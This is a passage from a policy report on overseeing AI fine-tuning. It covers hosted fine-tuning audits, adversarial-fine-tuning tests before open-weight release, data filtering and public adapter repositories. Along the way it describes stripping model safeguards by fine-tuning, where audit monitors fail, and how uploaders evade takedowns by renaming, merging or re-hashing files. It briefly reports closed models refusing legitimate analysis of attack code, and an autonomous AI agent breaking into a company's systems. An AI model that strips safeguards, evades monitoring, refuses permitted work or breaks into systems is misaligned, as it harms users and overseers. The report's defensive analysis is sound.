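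Thinking Machines' current terms would allow only part of this. The company must keep customer datasets confidential unless the law requires disclosure. It may share customer usage data only if it removes identities or combines the figures. It could give a verifier total compute figures now, but would need a legal order or different contracts before handing over records that identify a customer. The company also keeps customer content only for as long as needed to provide the service and comply with the law, so a rule that relies on later inspection should specify how long hosts must keep their records.

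Recorded hashes would let a court or regulator confirm later that a dataset is the one the customer used, but they don't reveal what the data contained. They also can't expose a job that the host left out of its records, which would take an independent check on the chips to find.

### How often an audit finds a harmful fine-tune

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the best evidence on what a host could detect. The researchers gave an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after training. The agent then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes based on published research and five harmless ones, all made from GPT models through OpenAI's service. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools.

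| What the auditor could use | Harmful fine-tunes caught, with 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard benchmark | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| The above, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Screening the data alone is not enough, because a dataset can produce a harmful model even if every example in it looks harmless. Testing the model alone did not work well either. The auditor did much better when it could use the data to decide how to test the model. A host can do this, but someone who sees only the finished adapter cannot.

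The 56.2% figure is uncertain because the false-positive rate is based on 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false positives, detection with every tool fell to 6.2%, while the smaller set of tools with the adapted benchmark still caught 45.3%. A host might do better with the smaller set. Some of the apparent errors were also useful, because the auditor had noticed accidental damage to a model's safeguards.

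Even a 1% false-positive rate would create a lot of work for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, an auditor with the 56.2% detection rate would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones. Either a person would have to review the flagged jobs, or the host would refuse many legitimate customers. The study also covered only supervised fine-tuning from a fixed dataset, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning or about a service where customers write their own training loop.

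### Who modified the model

When a customer supplies the data and a host does the training, it isn't obvious which of them modified the model. The European Commission describes a downstream modifier as someone distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. According to a footnote in its guidelines, whether someone fits this description needs a case-by-case assessment, and an important factor may be who controls the model's weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API".

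Under the footnote, OpenAI appears to be the modifier when customers use its fine-tuning service, because it holds both the base model and the tuned weights and decides how long customers can use them. If so, the customer doesn't become a provider through fine-tuning, and the tuned version counts as part of OpenAI's original model. This seems sensible, because OpenAI can test the tuned version itself.

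The footnote is harder to apply when someone fine-tunes a Llama-type model on Tinker, because it involves three parties. Meta created the base model but plays no part in the fine-tuning. Thinking Machines holds the weights during training but, according to its documentation, performs "the exact computation you specified". The customer chooses the data and the loss function, and can download the adapter afterwards. Thinking Machines is the modifier if control means possessing the weights, at least until the customer downloads the adapter, but the customer is the modifier if control means deciding what the weights become.

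The second reading is more convincing for adapters that customers can download. Elsewhere in the guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then puts it on the market is the provider, so owning the servers can't be decisive. Thinking Machines also claims no ownership of the changes customers make to its models. But the footnote could still produce odd results, as with Inkling 2 Small. On 5 November, Thinking Machines was both the model's original provider and the only holder of its weights. Once customers could download their adapters, the customer might have become the modifier of the same fine-tune, although nobody had trained anything further.

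The question has little practical effect under the current guidelines, because an adapter run uses far less than a third of the original model's compute. It would matter if regulators instead adopted a test based on the model's behaviour, since each party could then claim that the other was responsible. A drafter could avoid this dispute by making the host responsible for testing and records and the customer responsible for the data and intended use.

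### Whether hosts are a good place for control

The case for supervising hosts is strong when the base weights are closed, because every fine-tune has to pass through a company that can log it, test it and switch it off. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between offering access to a model and publishing its weights. The company accepts that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary access, but argues that it is less risky than open weights because the provider can monitor use, keep safeguards in place and revoke access. Thinking Machines has an interest in this argument because it sells such a service, but the argument is sound as long as the weights stay closed.

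Control depends much more on who has the base weights than on who has the adapter. A customer who downloads an adapter for a closed model can do little with it without the base weights. If the base model is open, blocking the download achieves little, because the customer could retrain the example adapter on rented chips for about $8.

Contracts can apply after a download, but they are much harder to enforce. Thinking Machines' July 2026 *Model Acceptable Use Policy* covers modified versions of the company's models and forbids customers from removing safeguards to produce prohibited material. But once the files are on someone else's computer, the company has no usage log and can't switch the model off.

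Hosts may have more influence over very large open models. A model with a trillion parameters needs 25 H100 chips just to hold its weights at 16 bits, or seven at 4 bits. Few people have that much hardware, so many will prefer a hosted service. Anyone with enough money can still rent the chips and avoid the service's checks.

OpenAI's withdrawal also reduces the number of closed models that customers can tune. If those customers switch to open-weight models, more fine-tuning will happen where a host's control is weakest.

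A regulator could still require every host to test models before and after fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' terms let it monitor customers but don't require it to, and a law could add that requirement. Egler and colleagues' standard benchmark has 330 harmful prompts. Running it on both versions of the example model, with 500-token answers, would take less than 2% of the adapter run's compute, not counting the compute needed to grade the answers. People determined to remove safeguards could go elsewhere, but many ordinary companies would have no reason to, and the test could show them when harmless training had made their model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

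## Judging a weight release by what fine-tuning could make of it

A company that hosts fine-tuning can refuse a job or switch off an adapter only while the work runs on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train adapters on them in private, and chip inspectors would miss most of those runs. Because the developer controls every copy only until release, some researchers and developers want to regulate the release itself and judge the model by how capable fine-tuning could make it, instead of by how it behaves when released.

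*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this proposal. The team works at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. They would assess an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced person could extract from it through fine-tuning. Under such a rule, whether training an adapter legally changes the weights no longer matters, because the assessor can try both adapters and full fine-tuning and use whichever result shows more capability. But the original developer then has to answer for changes that strangers might make.

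### The test, step by step

The assessor first chooses an attacker with a stated budget and a misuse specific enough to test, such as helping a novice make a known biological threat. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of attacker. The budgets in the table are illustrative, calculated at $4 per H100-hour with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Attacker | Illustrative budget | What it buys on the example model |
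|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, who changes no weights | None | Use of a copy that someone else has altered |
| Skilled developer with one machine and public LoRA tools | Eight H100s for a week, about $5,400 | LoRA training on about 7 billion tokens |
| Professional team | $100,000 | Full fine-tuning on about 85 billion tokens |
| Well-resourced organisation | $1 million | Full fine-tuning on about 850 billion tokens |

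Most people who download a model are in the first row, but the test budget should still be above zero. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The budget should therefore match the most capable attacker who might plausibly share the altered model.

Next, the assessor fine-tunes the model as that attacker would. The result may be more dangerous than anything the developer means to publish, so few people should have access to it. LoRA makes it easier to steal, because an adapter like the one in the example is a 0.4-gigabyte file that a thief could attach to the public base model after the release. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. On a literal reading, that duty could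 end on the day of release while the test adapter is still on the developer's servers. A drafter should require the developer to delete the adapter or keep protecting it.

The assessor then tests the original and fine-tuned versions with the same tools and compares the results with those of models that are already public. The public models should get the same fine-tuning, because otherwise the new model will seem to add more danger than it does.

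Tse and colleagues base the release decision on three risk zones. A developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer suspends the release.

They would repeat the tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. Outsiders can also make an unchanged model capable of more by inventing better fine-tuning methods. Retesting it after release can't bring the weights back, but it can inform the next release and warn those defending against misuse.

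### How the budget and the effort change the answer

A developer could make almost any release look safe by assuming a weak enough attacker. The attacker's assumed budget also has a sensible upper limit. Chip time to pretrain the example model would cost about $18 million at the table's prices, and an attacker with that much money could train a similar model without waiting for a release. For this model, the useful budgets run from a few thousand dollars to a few million.

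The assessor should state what data and expertise the attacker has, as well as a budget in dollars of chip time. Seven billion tokens is about 17 times what the example's rank-16 adapter could store, so even the skilled developer in the table is more likely to run out of good data than of computation.

The quality of the attempt matters as much as the budget. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b is a good example because outsiders reviewed the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR paid particular attention to a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four main biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the experts. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled the test. It also corrected an earlier version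 of the test that had overestimated the models' performance. A careless assessment can therefore underestimate or overestimate what fine-tuning could make of a model.

For this review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. Tse and colleagues worry about a similar route from professional team to ordinary user.

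Thinking Machines ran a narrower test before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. It fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests and found that they were still comparable to existing open-weight models on dangerous tasks. The company doesn't describe training them in the dangerous subjects, so the result is good evidence about skills that were masked by refusals but weaker evidence about what a determined specialist could add.

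Simulated attacks give only a lower bound on the most that someone could extract from a model, as *Deep Ignorance* points out, because a better attack might always do more. Tse and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that such attacks give "tighter upper bounds". A test can therefore show with more certainty that a model is too dangerous to release than that it is safe.

### Who requires the test

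The EU comes closest to requiring developers to judge a weight release by what fine-tuning could make of the model. Signing its Code of Practice is voluntary, but according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET, regulators will assume that developers who follow it comply with the AI Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. Signatories have to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's capabilities, and the EU lists fine-tuning as an example. Their testing must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario under study. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how they plan to distribute the model. A developer who publishes weights probably could not meet that standard by relying only on the model's refusals.

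However, the signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The example model is too small to be presumed to have systemic risk, so its developer could publish the weights without this test unless the Commission designated the model anyway. Some of the remedies also depend on the developer being able to take the model back. Signatories may have to "withdraw, or recall" the model if the risk becomes unacceptable, but they cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

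British government guidance is more direct, though developers can ignore it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls testing a model's worst-case capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". The institute's researchers consider audits with full access to the weights and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

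The US AI Safety Institute issued draft guidance on misuse in 2024. According to the digital-rights group CDT (2024), the first draft covered only deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or sexual abuse images, and left out bias and discrimination. CDT objected that a malicious user can fine-tune a model to reinforce harmful stereotypes. A ceiling test has the same weakness, because it measures only the misuses the assessor chose at the start.

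Tse and colleagues, who are developers, call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, but METR found that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for that level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Its framework also allows "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider can therefore check how OpenAI fine-tuned the model, but not how close the result came to stopping the release.

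Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Whether only the added risk should count

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can do with existing models and tools. If an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking another one deprives honest users and barely slows an attacker. Wallace and colleagues and Thinking Machines both relied partly on this argument. By this standard, most releases would be easy to approve today. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading closed models. With a model like that available, releasing the example model would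 add almost no risk.

Transformer calls this standard "a moving target", tied to companies' internal frameworks and applied without external oversight. METR's review shows that OpenAI had some outside scrutiny, though not from anyone with the power to stop the release. The moving-target complaint is harder to answer because small increases in risk can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If each new model is allowed to score two points higher than the best public model on a test of dangerous skill, ten releases could add 20 points even though every developer had passed. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review cumulative trends periodically. Comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date, as well as with its current rivals, would be a firmer solution.

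The EU allows comparisons under stricter conditions. A signatory to the Code can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which reduces some duties, including external evaluation. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full risk assessment, and the signatory needs detailed knowledge of it. A company therefore can't justify a release by comparing it to a rival's recent model that hasn't passed such an assessment.

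Models with equal scores can differ in risk, too. Thinking Machines considers it "important but not sufficient" that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities, and it also asks whether the model makes them easier to use. For instance, if a 70-billion-parameter model matched a trillion-parameter one, people could use the same skill with two H100s instead of 25.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model

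Before testing a model, a developer can try to limit how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute spent on training.

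The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess without reading them. The filtered models knew much less about this biology but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

They then attacked each model with two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened some of the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. The published curves average all four attacks, so they don't show whether LoRA was less effective than full fine-tuning.

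A prompt can still supply the information that filtering removed, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt. Filtering also seems unsuited to preventing tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the questions tested facts rather than practical ability.

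Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run of this kind costs about $50 in chip time, but creating the attack dataset and its related tests cost more than $200,000.

Later studies differ on how much protection filtering gives. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues also found that undoing a filter took more compute on larger protein models, rising from at most 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP at 650 million parameters to at least 1.4 × 10^19 at 3 billion. They think the compute needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which training confines the unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer can remove. Undoing the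 removal took about as many steps as undoing a strict filter.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. The model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model protected only by filtering to catch up with an unfiltered one. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, the $50 attack would cost about $1,000, which would still deter almost no one who already had the data.

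Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the resistance came from the missing knowledge. They rewrote the weights of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in a form that produces the same outputs, then fine-tuned it. Its score on new questions reached 54%, compared with 45% without the change and 60% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance. That goes beyond their evidence, since the score stayed below the unfiltered model's and their runs lasted 293 steps, not 10,000. But the experiment shows that a model can resist one fine-tuning method but not another, so a developer shouldn't use resistance to a single method to estimate the most capability that fine-tuning could produce.

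### Deciding when the ceiling is uncertain

The case for caution is that a developer can later release a model it wrongly held back, but can't undo a mistaken release. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats irreversibility as the reason that work done before release matters so much.

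Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. Open weights let small companies compete with large laboratories, let hospitals and others keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let researchers study a model's internal workings. Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* only because its models were public. Open weights also help defenders. Thinking Machines cites the team that won the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, with a model the team had fine-tuned to find and repair software flaws.

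Releasing a model in stages keeps some of these benefits while developers gather evidence. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage, but admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next one.

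Developers also need a safety margin, because the real ceiling may be higher than the measured one. The EU's signatories must allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability and for later improvements, but they have no set figure for how much to allow. Developers could estimate the margin by running the test at several budgets. If the dangerous score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has not found the ceiling and should wait. If the score levels off well below the limit, the developer has better grounds to publish, though a new method could still prove the estimate wrong.

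The limit may depend on where the model will be used. Tse and colleagues argue that a society with good cyber defences and screening of DNA orders can tolerate a more capable model. That makes sense for a service offered in one country, but published weights cross borders immediately, so the developer would also have to consider the least prepared places.

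## Overseeing public collections of adapters

Once a developer publishes a base model, other people can train adapters on it and share them through public repositories, which are websites where anyone can download model files. Hugging Face holds models of every kind, while Civitai specialises in image generators. An adapter's training is over by the time it is uploaded, so an overseer has to act on the file, the person who uploaded it or the company that stores it.

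### How an adapter circulates

An uploader posts the adapter's weights with a short configuration file and often a model card, a page that describes the model and its intended use. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the configuration file names the base model. When someone loads the adapter, the software loads the named base model and applies the adapter to it. The user can also merge the two and upload the result as an ordinary model.

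Adapters are small enough to share easily. On a 100-megabit home connection, the 0.4-gigabyte example adapter would download in about half a minute, and its base model in about three hours. The repository's operator can count the download but can't observe what the user does with the file.

### Counting adapters and fine-tunes

On 16 June 2026, Hugging Face listed 2,977,069 models, counting original models, adapters, full fine-tunes and compressed copies together. *hf derivatives monthly*, a table posted on the site by June 2026, separates these types for the 20 organisations whose models have the most derivatives (models made from an existing one). It gives no date or counting method, so its figures are only a rough guide.

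| Maker of the base model | Derivatives | Adapters | Adapters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 70% |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 52% |
| Black Forest Labs (image models) | 38,823 | 37,779 | 97% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 34% |
| Stability AI (image models) | 12,939 | 10,760 | 83% |
| All 20 organisations | 423,899 | 225,716 | 53% |

Another 166,570 of the derivatives are fine-tunes that the table doesn't class as adapters.

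The count depends heavily on the method. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later company report of 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 added a day during the first seven months of 2026.

Many of these files have few users. Hugging Face reported in March that about half of the models it hosts had fewer than 200 downloads, and that the top 0.01% accounted for nearly half of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning of an original, and 5% to models that had been modified once and then changed again with LoRA or a similar method.

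### Family trees based on what uploaders declare

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) give the most detailed map of these relationships in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the tags in which uploaders name a parent model. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, and some trees were nearly 40 generations deep. Adapters were much less likely than full fine-tunes to have descendants.

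Two-thirds of models had a model card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested that software wrote them. The licence changed between parent and derivative in 15% of pairs, often from restrictive terms to permissive ones, even where that might have broken the parent's licence. An overseer therefore can't assume that a base model's conditions still appear on its derivatives.

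The trees also leave out every relationship that an uploader didn't declare. That matters little for a study of general trends, but someone hiding a harmful model has a reason to leave the tag blank.

### Image adapters that depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models made to generate pictures of identifiable people. They used Civitai's API to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, 80% of which had a LoRA tag, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some models depicted people who were hardly famous, including a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

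They then examined 15,349 of the more popular versions of two image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict real people, of which 96% depicted women. Models of real people made up 18% of the Civitai sample but only 4% of the Hugging Face sample. None of the model cards mentioned the subject's consent. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

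The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its labels. Sexual use is probably more common than the labels suggest, because both sites restricted sexual content, which gave uploaders a reason not to mention it. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models had the tag "nude", but 14.5% had the tag "sexy".

### Language models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers language models whose makers deliberately removed refusals. The team searched Hugging Face for keywords associated with such models and for models by known producers, then had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models with refusals removed and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly posted by other people. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgement, and the count isn't limited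 to adapters, since some producers edit the weights directly.

Producers went from publishing about 89 originals a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a new tool reduced direct editing to a single command. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications built around such models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses.

A label such as "uncensored" is a poor substitute for testing a model. 10a Labs cites an earlier study of 8,608 models labeled this way, which found that they complied with only 74% of unsafe requests.

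### Upload rules and identity checks

Upload rules depend on uploaders describing their files honestly. Before May 2025, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but applied the ban mainly to the sample images on a model's page. According to Hawkins and colleagues, an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing modest samples. They suggest that repositories require evidence of consent before accepting any model of a real person. This requirement would affect only adapters that depict real people, but a repository would still have to recognise those adapters when uploaders don't disclose what they depict.

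Even the written rules can be unclear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a Hugging Face ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, and think models of real people probably break it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models.

Identity checks would make it harder for a banned uploader to return under a new name. They would most affect prolific uploaders, such as the Civitai user who had posted 975 celebrity models. But half of the 2,804 people who posted such models had posted only one, and checking an uploader's identity would provide no information about the file.

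Three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies of language models that 10a Labs found. Banning all three could still affect many models that have safeguards, because one of the accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, and the ones without safeguards were incidental to that work.

### Scans and tests

An automatic scan can search names, tags and cards for warning signs with almost no effort. It would have found Civitai's celebrity models, but it would miss the same files under a title such as "Test model". A scan can also check that the dimensions of an adapter's matrices fit the declared base model. This catches some careless or false declarations, but others will pass because many models share the same dimensions.

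Relabelling an adapter doesn't affect a behavioural test, in which the repository loads the adapter on its base model and examines the output. Such a test takes little computation. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the site grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million public models, which is about 2,500 a day if it took seven months. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed needs about a minute to generate 500-token answers to 330 harmful questions with a 70-billion-parameter model. Testing every new upload would then take about 40 chip-hours a day, even if all of them were that large. Text generation usually runs well below that speed, but even at a tenth of that speed, about 17 chips would be enough.

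The test works only if the repository has the right base model. A merged upload doesn't need a separate base, because it is already a complete model. Users can also load several adapters together, and testing each one separately would miss what the combination produces.

Testing whether an adapter can produce child abuse images could itself be a crime. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source as reports more than double* explains that developers couldn't check their models' safeguards because they risked liability for creating the images. The government's measure allows such testing, but a repository should leave it to organisations with legal authority and use other evidence to decide whether to remove a file.

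### Takedown and hash lists

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people was a large test of takedown. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic at the University of Zurich.

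Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save the files. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under generic names, so roughly a tenth of the deleted models, and possibly more, were still publicly available. The takedown did make the models harder to find, because users could not find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name and needed a separate index.

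Copies also make takedowns less effective for language models. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original and concluded that removing originals doesn't meaningfully reduce availability. But the copies were unevenly distributed, with one producer's 192 models accounting for about 1,800 of them, and a less popular model might disappear when its only file is removed. Applications also often get their models from sources other than Hugging Face. In their documentation, 43% referred to another registry, while 14% referred to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

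A repository can look for exact copies of banned files by comparing hashes. Wagner and Cetinic's records included each deleted model's hash, which stays the same when someone renames the file. If repositories had shared lists of these hashes, Hugging Face could have blocked unchanged copies at upload. But merging, compressing or re-saving a model in another format produces a new hash.

LoRA files have a further weakness, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product BA and therefore the same effect. A repository could instead compare what two adapters do to a given weight matrix:

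similarity = tr(B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ) / (‖B₁A₁‖ ‖B₂A₂‖)

Here tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and ‖BA‖ is the overall size of the change. The result is 1 if both adapters make the same change, even at different strengths. The software can avoid building the full-size products by multiplying the thin matrices in an order that gives 16 × 16 matrices for rank-16 adapters. For a merged copy, it could subtract the known base and compare the difference. The comparison would still miss an adapter that someone trained afresh on the same pictures.

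### A register that links adapters to bases

The configuration files and parent tags already serve as an informal register. A compulsory register could record each adapter's base model, its hash, and any earlier adapters it builds on. An overseer could then choose the right base model for a test, add up the compute of successive runs, and find related files when one proves harmful.

The register's main weakness is that uploaders supply the information. 10a Labs couldn't identify the base of 6.3% of the models it studied, mostly compressed copies of models with custom names. An uploader can also merge an adapter and present the result as an original model. Even an honest uploader may name an intermediary, since the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is a community account that republishes other developers' models in convenient formats. The register should therefore trace the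 chain back to the original developer, and the repository should check a sample of entries by comparing weights.

### Laws that apply to the file

Britain has created an offence that applies whether or not training changed a model's weights. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" intended for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. The definition includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it covers both separate adapters and merged models. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

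The offence depends on what a tool was made or adapted to do, so a general image generator doesn't qualify merely because someone could misuse it. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the target as AI models optimised to create this material. Relabelling such a file doesn't make it legal, but a person who downloads it can offer the defence that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it.

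The Act became law on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date it takes effect, but the official text marks section 72 as not yet in force. The official text is more reliable for individual sections, so a prosecutor or repository should check it before relying on section 72.

Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a companion offence for tools that generate purported intimate images of a person, including deepfakes. The offence could apply to some of the adapters that Hawkins and colleagues found, but a prosecutor would have to prove the adapters' purpose, which uploaders often conceal.

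### The repository's legal role

Under section 72, a repository doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This protects companies that can't inspect every upload, but it also gives them little reason to scan, because finding a suspicious file may start their duty to act. A regulator who wants repositories to scan would have to require it separately. The EU's Digital Services Act requires procedures for reporting and removing illegal content, which also depend on someone noticing it.

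The repository isn't usually the provider of the model either. The European Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a general-purpose model as its provider, even when another company hosts the file. Someone who uploads a small adapter normally doesn't become a provider, because training the adapter takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the base model. So for most adapters, neither the uploader nor the repository has a provider's duties under the AI Act. The repository's position could change if it also trained adapters for its users.

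### The burden on harmless adapters

10a Labs linked 12,360 repositories to the removal of safeguards, equal to about 0.5% of the 2.43 million models that Hugging Face held before this year's growth. If the same share applied to 2,500 new uploads a day, about 12 would be of this kind. Even if a scan caught all 12, a false-positive rate of 1% would lead it to flag about 25 other uploads, so about two-thirds of the flagged uploads would be false positives. As with hosted fine-tuning, a person would have to review the flagged files.

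Some people also have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. The AI Wire reports that when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack code, and its staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines.

A register entry would take uploaders little effort, since training software already fills in most of it. Identity documents and evidence of consent would be harder to provide, especially for hobbyists and for researchers who need to stay anonymous. A repository could ask for them only when an adapter depicts a real person or passes, say, 200 downloads. It isn't clear how many models the download threshold would exempt. Hugging Face put about half of its models below 200 downloads in March, while The AI Wire put the share at 85.6% in August. New uploads can't explain the difference, because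 even if none of them had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 59%. The repository would also need to combine downloads across copies of an adapter, or an uploader could stay below the threshold by posting it several times.
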